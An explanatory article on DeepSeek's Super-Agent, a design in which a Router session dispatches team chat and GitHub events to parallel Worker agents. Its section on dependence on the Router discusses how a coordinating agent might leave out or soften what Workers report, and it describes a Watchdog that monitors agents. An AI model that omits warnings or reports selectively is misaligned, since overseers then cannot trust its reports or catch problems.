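# DeepSeek's Super-Agent, an autonomous programming agent

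## What DeepSeek released, and what it builds on

Super-Agent is a design for an AI programming assistant that runs all the time. It follows a software team's chat groups and code repository, works on several problems at once, and proposes changes for people to check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose language models anyone can download, published the design, along with source code for a small working version, on the evening of 31 October 2026, Beijing time.

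The DeepSeek Harness team, which builds the company's agent software, published the design in a long technical article on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Its title translates as "Exploring Super-agent Design: Towards a More Autonomous Agent System". 爱范儿's *DeepSeek 重磅发布全新 Agent 架构* (2026), timed 21:59, described the article as just out, and 东方财富网's *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* (2026) reprinted the text at 22:35. The team released the code as dsh-superagent-prototype on GitHub, a website for storing and jointly editing software, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent*, a test of the code from 1 December, notes that the repository held a single commit (one recorded batch of changes), pushed 24 minutes before the article appeared. The repository therefore doesn't show how the team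 developed the code.

International coverage followed on 1 and 2 November, and much of it told a simpler story than the one DeepSeek had told.

### An article, a harness and a prototype

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a file editor or a command line, until a task is done. A harness is the software that runs this loop and supplies the model's tools, memory and permissions.

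The design article runs to about 16,000 Chinese characters. At the top of the 东方财富网 reprint, the team describes it as a discussion of architectural ideas for engineering practice, not a presentation of existing features of DeepSeek Harness. The article uses "super-agent" to mean a kind of system. The team wants such a system to feel like one continuous partner wherever people talk to it, work on several tasks in parallel, act on some matters without being told to, stay online, and recover from faults. The article is a specification with arguments and some experiments, and the system it describes is not available to download.

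DeepSeek Harness is older software that the company opened to developers in August 2026. The prototype is a bundle of plugins that runs on DeepSeek Harness and implements part of the design. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026), the prototype serves a single GitHub repository and grew out of the team's daily development work. It can also take requests from Feishu, ByteDance's workplace chat app.

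DeepSeek also runs an unreleased Super-agent for its own developers. It helps reproduce and fix bugs, responds to code reviews and works on DeepSeek Harness itself. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026) relays the GitHub page's caveats that the public version differs from the internal one, that some features in the article are still under development, and that the code is not ready for production use.

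DeepSeek calls the public code a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product", Constantin (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats* the day after the release. Several Chinese reports described it with similar caution. 爱范儿 emphasized that Super-agent was an exploration of architecture and not yet a formally launched product. 李 (2026), in *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*, called it closer to a new approach than a new product, and said it applies classic ideas from computer systems, such as scheduling and caching, to agents.

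The most widely circulated headlines did not mention that the agent was a prototype. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026) uses the word "prototype" in its first sentence, but its headline presents the agent as a competitor to Anthropic, the American company that makes the programming agent Claude Code. A day later, Kitson's *DeepSeek launches AI agent that can carry out programming tasks independently* (2026) described the release as a launch in both its headline and its opening line.

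A bigger problem than the word "launch" is that both reports credited the released software with following developers' conversations and offering solutions unasked. The design article describes that behaviour in the internal instance, but by default the public prototype only records that it would have responded to a message not addressed to it, and takes no action. 雷峰网 pointed this out in reference to Bloomberg's sentence.

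### One bug, from complaint to merged fix

The remaining terms come from ordinary software work and are easy to explain with a small bug. For its test, 雷峰网 planted several faults in a small ordering program. One left the leading zeros off times on receipts, so 9:05 would appear as 9:5.

Suppose a cashier complains about this in the staff's group chat. Someone eventually files the complaint as an issue, a numbered report on the program's GitHub page where people can discuss it. A developer takes the issue, prints a receipt to see the fault happen (programmers call this reproducing the bug), finds the line of code that formats the time, and corrects it in a separate copy. The developer then opens a pull request, a page that shows the old and new lines, to propose the change to the main version. Automatic tests run on the proposal. A colleague reads it and may ask for another test, and the developer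 revises. Once someone with the authority to decide is satisfied, they merge the pull request, which adds the correction to the main code, and the issue can be closed.

In a programming agent, a language model takes the developer's place. The model can only read and produce text, so a harness opens files and runs tests for it. The harness first gives the model the issue and a list of available tools. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the harness opens it and adds the contents to the model's next input. The model then requests an edit and a test run. If a test fails, the harness sends the error message back to the model and the process repeats. Chang, in *DeepSeek’s Harness team races to recruit talent in booming AI agent market*, compares the model to a brain and the harness to a nervous system. The Decoder describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

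A session is one continuous run of this kind, including its whole history of messages and actions. The model can use only as much of that history as fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Source files, test output and side discussions all take up space in this window.

Sessions also share nothing with each other by default. 字母榜's *详解Super Agent* (2026) compares the ordinary agent to a temporary worker, because it starts each session without what it worked out in the last, and only the user knows how all the tasks fit together. Suppose the same bug caused both the wrong times on the receipts and a second complaint, such as orders leaving the kitchen in the wrong sequence. Two sessions could each spend an hour on that bug, and the user would have to notice the overlap.

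Super-Agent is an attempt to automate that job. In the prototype, an approved user mentions the agent under the issue or in Feishu. The software opens a task with its own working directory and session, then posts the result, such as a pull request, in the original conversation. A web panel lists anything that needs human attention. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work* that the agent does not by default turn on automatic merging under its own account, because GitHub would credit the merge to that account. People therefore merge the changes unless the team's instructions name another account for automatic merging.

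The internal instance can start earlier, from a complaint in the chat, so in the receipt example no one would have had to write the issue. A screenshot in the design article shows the agent picking up a defect from a group conversation, tracing the cause and opening a pull request, although nobody had mentioned the agent. A second screenshot follows one task from a group chat into the review of a pull request on GitHub. It illustrates that a developer can settle on plan A in the chat, switch to plan B in a review comment, and have the agent change course. The team chose both cases, so they show that this has happened at DeepSeek but not how often.

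### The Harness team and its software

DeepSeek is known for its models, and its work on harnesses is recent. Cui Tianyi, a former quantitative trading specialist at Jane Street, joined in March 2026 to head the Harness team, according to Chang. The team became public on 20 May, when the DeepSeek researcher Deli Chen advertised two jobs in Beijing, for a product manager and a research and development engineer. In the post, which ForkLog reproduced, Chen promised a "Code Harness" built from the ground up and suggested, with laughing emojis, that people might call it DeepSeek Code. *China's DeepSeek Starts Hiring for Agent Harness Team* (Liu, 2026) reported that the recruits would take part in the full development of a desktop agent. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek wanted heavy users of existing programming agents and planned to have them work closely with its model researchers. In June,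 Cui was still interviewing candidates every day and complaining of an acute shortage of people.

On 13 August, twelve weeks after the job advertisements, DeepSeek released version 0.1 of DeepSeek Harness ("dsh") as a developer preview; Agentpedia quotes the announcement. The software starts with one typed command and opens a web interface where the user runs agents. Constantin describes it as an app for documents and spreadsheets as well as code.

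Its organising idea is that every capability is a plugin, a component that developers can replace. On the project's page, DeepSeek lists the plugins as including models, tools, sessions, storage, scheduling, the user interface, the agent loop and sandboxes (closed-off environments in which an agent can run code without affecting the rest of the machine). A small kernel, Cordis, loads and unloads the plugins and tracks the dependencies between them. Developers can try another company's model or a different way of storing files by editing a configuration file, without changing the source code.

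"Everything is a plugin" may well be accurate about how the code fits together, but the project invites outsiders to replace fewer than half of its services. noze's *DeepSeek Harness*, a company blog post, goes through a table in the project's documentation that assigns a role to each of 56 services. The table marks 26 as intended extension points and 29 as core, including the session log and the machinery that registers and runs tools. The agent loop has a category to itself.

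Two other features of DeepSeek Harness matter for what the team built next. The first is an append-only session log of everything the model sees: instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results, and any text the software inserts. A developer can search the log, replay or resume a run, or branch off partway through. Such a record is nearly essential for a system meant to run many sessions with nobody watching, since people will often want to know afterwards why an agent did what it did. The second feature is a choice of several modes. The standard mode offers all the tools, while a minimal one gives the model only a command line and a file editor, so that developers can compare models without the other tools.

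When DeepSeek released the preview of its harness, TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) reported the company's warning that the software was changing rapidly and that updates might break compatibility. The Super-Agent prototype, released eleven weeks later, runs on the harness and carries the same risk. DeepSeek's instructions call for version 0.2.1-rc.3 of the harness, which 雷峰网 used in its test. The "rc" stands for release candidate, a trial version that precedes a finished one.

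### What "super" means

According to 雷峰网, Cui explained on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, that "super" in the name means "above". Programmers already used the word "subagent" for a helper that an agent starts and gives part of its task. A super-agent is an extra layer of coordination above agents that are already working, and the name does not imply unusual intelligence or power.

Chinese readers were especially likely to miss this, because the usual translation picks the wrong sense of "super". 李 translates the term as 超级智能体, roughly "super-intelligent agent", with the "super" of "superpower". DeepSeek also uses the term a little loosely. In Cui's explanation the super-agent is the upper layer, while in the design article the word covers the whole system, including the agents underneath. The article calls the upper layer the Router, a permanent session that talks to people and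 assigns tasks. It calls the agents below the Router Workers, and each has its own session.

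## The case for one dispatcher and many separate workers

DeepSeek placed a Router above the Workers to address the limits of people as much as those of models. In the design article, the Harness team argues that the model limits what an agent can achieve in a single task, while human attention limits how many tasks can run at once. Over the past year, models have become better at finishing a task without someone watching each step, but 爱范儿 pointed out that people's capacity to manage tasks has not grown as fast.

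### Attention as the limit

With ordinary agents, users who have several sessions open must switch between them and remember what each one contains. The team observed that a person can usually follow only 3 to 5 active sessions. This is an impression from practice, not a measured result, and the team does not say how many people it is based on or define an active session. Global Times left out "usually", which made the figure sound a little firmer.

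The argument does not depend on the exact number, since a company could still easily run more agents than its developers could supervise even if each person could follow ten sessions. It does depend on what takes up developers' attention. Software can take over the switching and remembering, but people still have to judge the finished work, and the team expects developers' role to shift towards making high-level decisions and accepting or rejecting results. If a developer can carefully review eight pull requests a day, workers that produce thirty will mostly lengthen the review queue.

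The same concern affects how often the agent speaks. Constantin quotes a rule from the prototype's manual, "Take as little human attention as possible", and a warning from DeepSeek that a shared agent can distract everyone on the team at once. According to 字母榜, DeepSeek counts every message, notification, question and setting as a burden on users, and thinks designers should cut any that aren't useful enough to justify it. Under the prototype's rules, the agent stays silent while it works and speaks again when a result is ready, someone has to make a decision, or it cannot complete the task.

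Several sessions take more computing than one because they process more text. 字母榜 describes the design as using tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) to save human time.

### Why the team rejects a single loop

The team wants the system to be continuous, efficient, proactive and persistent. Continuous means that users deal with one agent in chat and on GitHub and never have to wonder whether a given session contains a given fact. Efficient means that the agent replies quickly, does several complex tasks well in parallel, and takes the next instruction before it has finished the last. Proactive means that it follows the events around it and starts on those worth handling, but otherwise keeps quiet. Persistent means that it is always online, works in the user's real environment, and recovers by itself when something goes wrong.

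An ordinary agent alternates between model output and tool calls in a cycle programmers call a ReAct loop, for "reasoning and acting". The team thinks that simply connecting one such loop to chat and email would require a great deal of human maintenance. New instructions have to wait while a slow tool runs, and details from different tasks get mixed up. An agent on someone's laptop stops when the laptop goes offline. The loop also usually starts only when a person types a prompt, so it can't respond to events on its own.

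Programmers can remove some of these obstacles while keeping a single loop, by feeding events into it and moving it to a server. DeepSeek has built a loop that runs slow tool calls in the background while the session accepts new messages, although 爱范儿 notes that DeepSeek Harness leaves this off by default. But a single loop still makes its decisions one after another, and all its tasks share one context window. The two-layer structure addresses these two problems, while other parts of the design deal with events, storage and restarts.

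The team argues that similar constraints lead to similar designs, so a personal assistant and a programming agent may end up with much the same architecture if both have to stay online and respond to many events at once. It does not claim that no other structure would work. The team also concedes that it offers no new theory, as 钱, 张 and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek发布最新Agent架构 让AI指挥AI*.

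### Continuity against throughput

A busy agent has to divide incoming events among sessions, and the two simplest ways to do this both have a serious drawback. In the restaurant program, suppose a cashier complains in the staff chat that receipts show 9:5 instead of 9:05. A cook reports that orders reach the kitchen in the wrong sequence. Then the manager adds that refund slips also show the wrong time.

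If one session handles everything, the cashier's message is already in its history when the manager's message arrives, so the model can treat the refund slips as part of the same job. The team wants this continuity. But the session works on one thing at a time, so the cook waits until the receipts are done. By then the context window contains source files and test output unrelated to the kitchen. The team says mixing these details also makes the results worse.

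If every event gets a new session, all three jobs start immediately, which maximizes throughput, the amount of work finished in a given time. But the manager's session contains nothing about the cashier's complaint, so it may produce a second fix for the same line of code, and the chat may receive two different accounts of one bug.

Users of ordinary agents avoid both extremes by deciding which session should get each message. The team wants software to make that decision, so it puts continuity and execution in different layers. A permanent Router keeps the overview and talks to people, while separate Workers do the jobs in parallel. The same arrangement could serve a personal assistant. Someone might discuss a trip, a tax form and a birthday present in one chat, and the Router would assign a Worker to each topic.

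Users of such a system would hardly notice sessions. The team regards manual session management as largely a habit inherited from language model APIs. Sessions had come to both hold the model's context and organise the user's projects. Once designers separate these two functions, they can show users their tasks in whatever form works best.

### What the Router does

The Router receives all requests from people, whichever channel they use, and sends the replies. It also serves as the system's memory, collecting information and decisions that concern more than one task and keeping track of the order of events. For example, if a user chooses plan A in the chat and then plan B on GitHub, the Router has to record that B came later.

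The Router does not carry out tasks itself, because a Router busy with a long test run would hold everyone else up. The team suggests it may not even need Bash, the command-line program agents commonly use to run code. The prototype gives its Router Bash anyway, and 雷峰网, which read the source code, did not consider this a problem.

The Router only has to recognise what a message is about, pass the job to a Worker and write short replies. In the team's experience, this is often simpler than it looks, and a lighter model is usually fast and capable enough. In its test, 雷峰网 used DeepSeek's lighter V4.1-Flash as the Router and V4-Pro for the Workers.

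The team found that batching makes a single session that everyone depends on less of a bottleneck than it appears. While the model is working on an answer, the system holds any new events, then puts them all into the next model call. Each message gets its own call and a quick response when traffic is light, and each call carries several messages when traffic is heavy, without anyone having to change a setting.

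Batching saves time because a model processes its whole input in parallel (the prefill stage) but generates its output one token at a time. The Router's input is typically long and its output short, so a call with several messages takes only slightly longer than a call with one. The time per decision therefore falls as the queue grows (from 6.4 seconds to 1.6 in DeepSeek's experiments, according to 李).

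This is limited by the size of the context window and by the model's ability to handle every message in the batch correctly. Users would probably notice the second limit first, because a model that overlooks one message in twelve has dropped somebody's request.

### The difference from an agent team

Many existing systems also have one agent that directs others. In a typical agent team, the leader breaks a single complex task into steps and gives them to the members. The steps depend closely on each other. For example, one member may be unable to finish the receipt page until another has settled the data format. The leader therefore needs a lot of reasoning to understand the task in detail, plan it and constantly coordinate the members. The Router receives many tasks and does not split them. It has to recognise that the refund slips belong with the receipts, but not work out how to fix either.

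字母榜 raised the comparison because Anthropic had published an article a few days earlier. According to 字母榜, the article's main point was that many subagents are less efficient than a single agent. 字母榜 replied that Super-Agent is entirely different.

The team itself writes that an agent team would also count as a two-layer system if a prompt kept its leader from doing the work and had it hand out separate tasks. The difference is therefore mostly in how people divide the work, and it lasts only while the tasks stay fairly independent. If the receipt bug and the kitchen bug turn out to need a joint redesign, the Router must either give both to the same Worker or take on a leader's duties.

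### What the Workers do

Each Worker has one task, a full set of tools and its own context, free of files and messages from other jobs. Because Workers write the code and so determine its quality, the team would usually give them the strongest model. A Worker can start subagents, or be an agent team itself, without any change to the Router, so a single Worker could take on the joint redesign.

Workers never send messages directly to people. Their reasoning and tool calls stay inside the system. They report their progress and main conclusions to the Router, which writes the reply. If workers replied directly, the cashier might get three messages about one complaint, each from a session with no record of the others.

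Workers do not usually communicate with each other. The team expects most conflicts between them to arise in a shared place such as a pull request. Super-Agent treats the series of events in one such place as a Thread, and a Worker can have a subscription that delivers the Thread's later events directly to it. Two Workers subscribed to the same Thread receive the same comments and test results, which gives them a chance to notice that their work conflicts and resolve it. In the few cases that need coordination across tasks, the Router passes information between Workers.

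This helps less when a conflict has no shared Thread. Suppose, as before, that one bug causes both the wrong receipt times and the wrong kitchen sequence. Two Workers could investigate the complaints under separate issues, and neither would receive the other's events.

The Router is better placed to spot the overlap because, by 李's account of the design, it can observe every event, including those that go straight to Workers. But the Router is not supposed to investigate the code, and the complaints look unrelated until one of the Workers reports a cause. By then the other may have spent nearly as long on the same bug. The user no longer has to notice the duplication, but the system may still do most of the duplicated work.

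### Splitting the Router

DeepSeek's team writes that one Router session is enough for the team's current size. For heavier loads, it suggests adding several layers of filters within the Router or splitting the Router into parallel sessions (sharding). For instance, three sessions could each handle a third of the chat groups and together make up to three times as many decisions.

Splitting the Router into separate sessions means they no longer share memory. Suppose one session covers the staff chat and another covers GitHub. A user settles on plan A in the chat, then switches to plan B in a GitHub review comment. The chat session has no record of the comment, so if the user asks there how the work is going, the answer may describe the old plan. Adding more sessions allows more decisions at once but leaves each session with less of the history.

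The conflict between continuity and throughput therefore recurs in the upper layer. The team acknowledges this and expects the trade-off to last until someone solves global memory, which would mean giving many sessions a shared, up-to-date record. 雷峰网 lists how to scale the Router among four questions that the article leaves open.

### Depending on what the Router reports

雷峰网's main objection is that people who stop watching each agent depend on the Router to tell them what the agents are doing. It asks how they would find out if the Router left something out. 雷峰网 illustrates the problem with a story about the adviser Wei Zheng, who told Emperor Taizong of the Tang dynasty that a ruler sees clearly by listening to many people and goes blind by trusting only one. Wei's example was the second Qin emperor, who relied on the eunuch Zhao Gao and did not know that the empire was in chaos.

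Mistakes in finished work are easier to catch, because a reviewer can see a bad fix in the pull request even if the Router described it wrongly.

An omission leaves the reviewer nothing to look at, and it is harder to recognise because the agent is silent both while a Worker is busy and when a request never reached one. In 雷峰网's test, the prototype lost several requests without any notice. The fault was in the code that collects notifications from GitHub, not in the Router model's judgement, but the person waiting for an answer could not tell the difference.

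The choice of a lighter model for the Router is also harder to justify. The team argues that handing out tasks is easy, but the same session also keeps the shared memory and turns the Workers' reports into replies. Suppose a Worker reports that its fix passes the tests but may slow down large orders. If the Router passes on only the first half, the user gets a confident answer from the weaker model and doesn't see the stronger model's warning.

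The team has only a partial answer. It treats what users should see of their tasks as a separate product question and defers it to later in the article. According to 雷峰网, the article's last section still leaves open how people can step in at any time once sessions are no longer visible. Even a good way to step in would help only after someone had noticed a problem.

The existing software lets developers check on work without going through the Router. They can search the harness's session log, and the prototype's web panel shows which Workers are running. 雷峰网 used the panel to establish that no Worker had started on the lost requests. But developers have to suspect a problem before they look there, and checking regularly takes up some of the attention that the Router saves.

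## How events become work, and how the agent keeps running

The Router hands out work, which reaches it mainly as events in the team's chats, mail and code repository. These events, called Triggers in the design article, include chat messages, emails, calendar reminders, review comments and automatic test results.

The bug on the restaurant's receipts illustrates what happens to an event. A developer complains to colleagues in the team's group chat, "Receipts are printing 9:5 again," without mentioning the agent. Later a pull request with a fix appears, and the developer comments that the correction belongs in a different part of the code. DeepSeek illustrated these two halves with separate cases from its internal instance, and 字母榜 joined them in much the same way to explain the design. The public prototype implements only some of the steps.

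### Two filters

Most group chat messages require nothing from an agent. 李 explains that if a model had to consider every message from scratch, the delay and computing cost would be too high. The team therefore filters messages twice before any work begins.

The first filter is ordinary program code. It checks facts that need no interpretation, such as which platform and group a message came from and whether the sender, a person or a bot, is on an approved list. The team can set the software to ignore a source, to respond there only to explicit requests, or to treat its messages as candidates. The complaint about receipts gets through only if someone has set the developers' chat to "candidate". Under "explicit requests only", the filter would drop the complaint because it doesn't mention the agent.

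A language model then compares each candidate, along with its context, to policies that the team has written in ordinary language. The team can add a policy or switch one off by editing a sentence. According to 字母榜, the model has to tell a passing complaint from a problem that needs attention, a distinction that nobody can express as a fixed rule. "Receipts are printing 9:5 again" could be either, but it needs no fix if the previous message says that someone has reinstalled last year's version for a demonstration.

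Programmers call this arrangement a fast path and a slow path. A short routine that needs little compute handles the common cases, and a slower, more flexible one handles the rest. Once a frequent judgement is clear and stable, the team recommends moving it to the fast path by turning it into code. For example, if the model has dismissed a bot's daily lunch menu fifty times, a one-line rule can dismiss it from then on.

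The two filters fail in different ways. A developer can read the rules in the code to see why a message was dropped, but the rules don't check its content, so a report of a serious fault is lost if it comes from a group that nobody listed. The model can recognise a fault described in unexpected wording, but it may treat two similar complaints differently, and the author of a policy can't be certain how the model will apply it.

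Teams will also notice more often when the agent acts on a joke than when it ignores a real bug. Someone sees the result of acting on a joke and can complain and tighten the policy, but the agent stays silent whenever it ignores something, whether or not it was right to. A team that adjusts its filters only in response to complaints will probably make them too strict.

### Following the bug from chat to GitHub

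The complaint passes both filters and reaches the Router. No Worker is handling this conversation yet, so the Router creates one and gives it the job. The conversation under that chat topic forms a Thread, as do the messages in one email chain or the comments under one pull request. The new Worker is subscribed to the Thread that started its job.

From then on, a program sends new messages in the Thread straight to the Worker. If a colleague adds, "Only before ten in the morning, I think," the Worker receives this clue without the Router making a model call to forward it. 字母榜 compares this to a customer reporting further problems directly to the repairer who has taken the job, instead of going through the service desk. This is the fast path again, while events in Threads without a subscriber take the slow path, through the Router's judgement.

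The Worker finds the cause and opens a pull request, which starts a second Thread. A Worker can subscribe to several related Threads, so this one can follow both the chat topic and the pull request. When the developer comments on GitHub that the fix belongs in the shared time-formatting function, the comment goes directly to the Worker that wrote the first fix.

The Worker's history still contains the source files, the test results and the reasons for its first choice. A new session would have to collect all of that again before it could understand the comment.

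Several Workers can also subscribe to one Thread. For example, a second Worker that is redesigning the receipt layout might follow the same pull request. It would receive the developer's comment too, and so learn that a function it relies on is about to change. The Workers can still conflict, though. If the developer writes, "Please correct the refund slips as well," both could start on the slips before either sees what the other has done.

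The delivery program can identify where someone posted a comment but not what the comment is about. People often raise new matters in old conversations. For example, the developer might add under the same pull request that card payments fail on Sundays. The Worker can hand such an event back to the Router for assignment, or cancel its subscription if the whole Thread has moved away from its task. This relies on the Worker's model to recognise where its job ends. If the Worker takes on the payment problem itself, two unrelated jobs share one context window, which separate Workers are meant to prevent.

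### The context window as a cache

A Trigger is often meaningless on its own. If a developer comments, "No, put it in the shared one," the model can't act on it without context that shows what "the shared one" is. The software that passes the comment to the model has to decide how much context to include. Too much fills the context window and dilutes the model's attention. With too little, the model has to call tools repeatedly to find what is missing, which adds steps. 李 quotes the team's view that wasting the context window wastes the model's intelligence.

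The team solves this by managing the window like a cache, the small, fast memory where a processor keeps the data it will probably need next while the rest stays in larger, slower memory. Two operations move text in and out of the window. Their names come from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions.

Inlining means putting text that the model will probably need soon directly into its input, which saves a tool call. Similarly, a compiler inlines a short function by copying its code to the place that uses it, which saves a jump to another part of the program.

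Spill means keeping long or rarely needed text outside the context window and leaving only a summary or reference inside. The model can use the reference to fetch the full text. Compilers similarly spill values into main memory when they run out of registers, the few storage slots within the processor.

To choose what to inline, the team relies on locality, the tendency of programs to need data that is close in time or position to data they have just used. It starts with very little and adds information in steps:

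- The first version of an event contains only the ID of the object concerned, such as a comment, and a summary of its content.
- The next adds the IDs of closely related objects.
- Then come pieces of neighbouring content, such as the first 50 characters of an item, the chat messages on either side, the message to which someone is replying, or adjacent comments in a code review.
- Anything beyond a fairly small length limit spills out of the window.

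The neighbouring comments show what "No, put it in the shared one" refers to, because a colleague has just asked whether the fix should go in the receipt template or the shared function. The Worker can start editing without looking anything up.

The team says the simplest way to handle material over the length limit is to cut it off there and give the model a way to read the rest. This suits a long email that opens with its main point. But an automatic test's log may run to 900 lines with the decisive error near the end, so the model has to recognise that it needs to read further. Developers could include the end of a log instead of the beginning, but they would have to make such choices separately for each kind of object.

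The same two operations give the Router access to old jobs. It can't keep the full history of every task in its window, especially once most events go directly to Workers. The software therefore gives each Trigger, Thread and Worker session a unique ID, and whenever it shows the model one of these objects, it includes the IDs of related ones. The model can follow these references from one object to the next, which the team calls chain of recall.

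Three weeks after the fix, the developer replies to the original complaint in the chat and asks whether refund slips are also correct now. The Router reads the Thread and finds the ID of the Worker session that handled the complaint. The session's record gives the ID of the pull request's Thread. There, the Router finds the developer's comment about moving the correction to the shared function, which refund slips also use. The Router can answer after these three lookups, without holding the whole job in its context window.

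The team claims only that chain of recall eases the Router's loss of earlier information over long periods. One difficulty is knowing where to start. If the developer asks about refund slips in a new chat topic instead of replying to the old message, the new Trigger has no link to the earlier job. The Router must then rely on what is still in its window or search for the job.

At each link, the model also has to judge from a short summary whether to go further. For example, the summary "Corrected time format on receipts" doesn't show that the change also affected refund slips. A Router that stops there could tell the developer that nobody has dealt with the refund slips, and then assign a Worker to a job that another Worker finished three weeks ago.

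### Early action

When the developer first complains, nobody has asked for a fix, and colleagues may still be discussing whether the receipts are wrong. The team wants the agent to be able to start anyway, so it borrows a method from processors called speculative execution. When a program can continue in two ways, the processor often predicts which way it will go and computes ahead. This saves time when the prediction is right, and the processor discards the results when it is wrong.

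DeepSeek has set up a policy called "silent reproduce and fix" in one of its internal user groups, according to 爱范儿. When someone reports a bug or discusses a change, the agent tries in the background to reproduce the fault, find its cause and fix it. It submits a result only if it has confirmed the problem and found a relatively simple fix. Otherwise it stays silent. In the case DeepSeek showed, the agent's pull request appeared while team members were still discussing solutions in the chat.

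字母榜 contrasts this with an ordinary agent that says it is analysing the message, sends a progress update ten minutes later, and reports after half an hour that it could not reproduce the bug. The user gains nothing from these three messages. A personal assistant could also act early. When a meeting invitation arrives, it could check the calendar, gather background material and draft a reply for its user to approve.

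A wrong guess wastes a tiny fraction of a second on a processor, but a Worker running the strongest available model may read files and run tests for twenty minutes before it gives up. If one attempt in four leads to a fix that people merge, each merged fix takes, on average, as much computing as four attempts.

Whether this pays depends on how often the guess is right and on what a wrong one costs the people who see it. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt produces a useful fix, *B* the value of that fix, and *C* the computing cost of an attempt. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt ends in a pull request that people reject, and *R* the cost of reviewing it. Early action is worthwhile on average when

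*pB* > *C* + *qR*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attempt costs $2 in computing, a useful fix saves a developer half an hour worth $30, and a bad pull request takes $15 of someone's time to review and reject. If the agent never submits a bad fix, acting early saves money when more than one attempt in fifteen succeeds. If one attempt in five ends in a bad pull request, more than one in six has to succeed, because reviewing the bad ones adds an expected $3 per attempt, which is more than the computing costs.

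The policy requires a confirmed problem and a simple fix, which both reduce the risk of wasting a reviewer's time. But a simple fix may hide a fault without removing its cause. In the example, adding the missing zero in the receipt template would be very simple, but it would leave the same error on the refund slips. The developer caught this in the review.

Silence also has drawbacks. A developer who decides to repair the receipts by hand cannot tell from the chat that a Worker is already trying, so both may finish the same fix. The agent may also withhold useful partial results. If a Worker works out exactly how to reproduce the bug but finds only a complicated fix, the agent reports nothing under the rule as 爱范儿 describes it. A programmer would often welcome the steps to reproduce the bug, because reproducing a fault can take longer than fixing it.

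Acting early also requires work that the system can throw away, such as edits in a separate copy of the code, which nobody has to undo if the attempt fails. The meeting example presumably stops at a draft because a message can't be taken back once someone has read it. 字母榜 points to similar limits in Claude Duet, an Anthropic assistant then available in preview. Duet can read information and prepare replies by itself, but it needs a person's approval to send a message, make a payment, sign a document or delete anything. It also runs its background checks only every few hours, so that they don't quickly use up the customer's allowance.

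According to 字母榜, Super-Agent's rule is to act only when someone asks it to or a written rule allows it. It may repair receipts unasked because someone on the team wrote a policy beforehand that allows it.

### New instructions during a long job

The developer comments on the pull request while the Worker is running the program's full test suite. The subscription delivers the comment immediately, but in an ordinary loop the Worker can't read it until the tests end, so the fast delivery achieves little.

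DeepSeek uses the loop that runs slow tools in the background, a method programmers call asynchronous execution. Web servers do something similar when they keep serving visitors while a disk fetches a file. 字母榜 compares this to a waiter who passes an order to the kitchen and attends to other tables until the food is ready. In the receipt example, the Worker starts the tests, reads the comment a few seconds later, cancels the tests and begins work on the shared function.

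The model then has to track which version each result belongs to. If the Worker doesn't cancel the tests, their results come back after it has started on the new plan. Any failures may be in code it has already abandoned, and passing tests don't show that the new code works. A blocking loop avoids this confusion because each result arrives before the model does anything else.

Instructions can also arrive through different channels. The Router records the order of decisions. The design article calls it the system's sequence point, a term from programming languages such as C for a moment by which everything earlier has taken effect.

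This works well when one person changes their mind, but less well when two people disagree. If the head of the team chooses the template in the chat and a new colleague asks for the shared function on GitHub five minutes later, the order of the messages does not settle which instruction the agent should follow. The team's policies would have to specify whose decision counts, or the agent would have to ask.

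### Loop, record and workplace

To keep the agent running when a laptop goes offline, the team separates three things that an ordinary agent keeps in one place. The model's loop runs in the cloud, a database stores each session's history, and the code, files and tools stay wherever the work has to happen. The idea comes from cloud databases, which often separate storage machines from computing machines so that engineers can replace or add either kind without disturbing the other.

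The working environment can be a person's own computer. According to 爱范儿, the computer needs only a small background program, called a daemon, that receives commands from the cloud and returns the results. If the receipt bug showed up only with a particular printer connected to the developer's laptop, the Worker, running in the cloud, could send the laptop a command to print a test receipt to a file and then read the file.

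Reports differ on what happens if the developer shuts the laptop. 钱 and colleagues write that tasks can continue while the computer is offline. 爱范儿 says in a heading that the AI can keep working with the computer switched off, but explains in the text that these tasks can continue once the device is back online.

Both can be true, probably because the parts are separate. The model and the session's history remain available in the cloud, so the Worker can still read comments or work on files stored elsewhere. Anything that needs the laptop's printer has to wait. The owner therefore gains less when more of the job depends on the laptop. If a developer keeps all code and tools there, the agent can discuss the work overnight but can't do much of it.

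The arrangement's benefit is clearer when a cloud machine fails. As 字母榜 notes, the record survives a restart because it is stored separately. A new process can load the session's history and carry on. DeepSeek's harness can already resume a run this way, using its log of what the model saw.

However, the log records what the model saw, which may not match what happened. The Worker might send the command to open a pull request just before its machine fails. The log then contains the command but no result, so the restarted session can't use it to determine whether the pull request exists. Rerunning a test does no harm, but opening a second pull request gives the reviewers a duplicate. Engineers usually prevent this by checking whether a command took effect before they repeat it, or by designing commands that have no further effect when repeated. An agent that restarts itself without supervision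 needs the same precautions.

### The Watchdog

The agent can restart from its stored history, but something has to detect when it needs to. The team gives this job to a Watchdog, a separate process outside the agent. The name comes from a countdown timer in computers that have to run unattended. The main program must reset the timer regularly. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and restarts the machine.

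An agent can stay busy without making progress. The Worker on the receipt bug, for example, might change a line, run the tests, see them fail, change the line back and start again, all night. A timer would not detect this, because the session remains busy. DeepSeek's Watchdog therefore examines the work itself. According to 爱范儿, it checks whether a task is progressing or stuck in a useless loop, and tries a repair if it finds a problem. 字母榜 adds that it looks for work that has gone in the wrong direction, and compares it to a restaurant manager who checks how much salt the cook uses as well as whether the stove is on.

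The Watchdog has to be outside the agent because the agent would have trouble noticing that its own session had gone wrong. Each new step builds on a history that contains the reasoning that led to the problem. If the Watchdog restarts the agent with the same history, the model may well return to the same loop. The Watchdog would have to change something, for instance by adding a warning, removing the failed attempts or giving the job to a new Worker.

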